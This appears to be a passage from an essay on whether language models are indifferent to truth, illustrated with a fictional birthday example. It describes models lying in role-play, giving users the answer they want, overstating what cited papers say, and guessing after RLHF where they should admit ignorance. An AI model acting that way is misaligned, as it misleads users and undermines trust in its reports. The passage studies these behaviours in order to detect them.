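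These theories face a well-known difficulty with frogs, which snap at flies but also at other small, dark, moving things. Philosophers disagree about whether the frog's visual state represents a fly or just something small, dark and moving. Pretraining raises the same difficulty. A state that helps a model predict "14 March" might represent Edith Marlow's birthday or only what newspapers print about it, and training would have kept it either way.

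The reply is therefore strongest for training on forecasts and reliable checks, where a state that tracked only popular opinion would lose reward whenever popular opinion was wrong. It is weaker for pretraining, and weakest for training on approval from people who cannot check the answers, where selection may favour states that track what pleases them. This reasoning assumes a teleological theory, which many philosophers do not accept.

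### Evidence and testimony

People do not compare their beliefs directly with the facts either. Almost everyone who knows when Edith Marlow was born learned it from her family, a certificate or a newspaper. A historian who checks the obituary and repeats its misprinted date is wrong, but she isn't bullshitting. Fisher makes the same comparison, arguing that people who say false things because they have acquired false beliefs are not bullshitters, even if their evidence was poor. This argument contradicts premise 3, that words and other people's reactions cannot put a system in touch with the facts.

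The comparison with a historian shows that learning from text does not rule out a concern for truth. It also supports the use of answer keys, which are a kind of testimony. It does not support relying on approval from raters who don't know the answer and don't check, because a historian guided only by such approval would not be learning about the past.

But people who care about truth do more than accept testimony. They look for another source when two records conflict, and they notice when events contradict what they expected. A model that generates an answer in one go does neither while answering, though one with a search tool can. Under Fisher's definition, a model that checks any source at all would not count as indifferent to truth. That seems too generous, because a model could open a document and then make claims that go well beyond it, as GPT-5.2 often did when citing research papers.

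### Telling indifference from ignorance

An error alone cannot separate the two. One also needs to know what information the model has, and whether its answer would have changed if that information had been different. This suggests four patterns:

| Explanation | The model's information | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Does not vary with the fact | Cannot depend on the fact |
| Honest error | Comes from a mistaken source | Follows the information |
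| Lying | Varies with the fact | Changes so as to hide the fact |
| Indifference | Varies with the fact | Stays the same |

To rule out ignorance, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) starts, much as the MASK benchmark does, from answers that the model gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers ask each question five times and discard the questions on which the model disagrees with the facts. If the model contradicts its remaining answers when playing a role, ignorance cannot be the reason. Role-play is a poor test of indifference, though, because an actor who speaks as his character may still care a great deal about the truth.

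A model that always gives the same answer also needs a further check. The small Qwen model that always answered "yes" would fit the last row of the table, but simply changing the threshold made its answers depend on its information. Probes can help where the output probabilities don't reflect that information at all. But Sturgeon and colleagues warn that a probe trained on plain sentences could be inaccurate when the model is in a conversation.

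A model can also be indifferent to whether it knows the answer. In the shop, when the list did not specify a feature, Llama-3-8b replied that it did not know in 62.3% of cases before RLHF and 9.7% afterwards. It could have given that correct reply every time, both before and after RLHF, because its input showed that the entry was missing.

If a model guesses freely but abstains once the question mentions a penalty for wrong answers, it must have some information about its own uncertainty. This behaviour doesn't settle whether the model is indifferent to truth, however. It would fit an honest speaker who took the original question as a request for a best guess, and it would also fit Frankfurt's bullshitter, who attends to the facts only as far as they affect whether he can get away with what he says.

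A more direct experiment would train two copies of a model on obituaries of Edith Marlow that are identical except for her birthday, which is 14 March in one and 2 June in the other. Researchers would first ask each copy for her birthday in a neutral setting, to confirm that it had learned its own date. They would then ask again as a user who hopes the answer is 2 June. If each copy still gives the date it learned, that information is guiding its answer. If both answer 2 June, what they learned no longer affects the answer, as we would expect if the models were indifferent to truth. A third copy, trained on neither obituary, would show whether a model that doesn't know the date admits this or gives the date the user wants.
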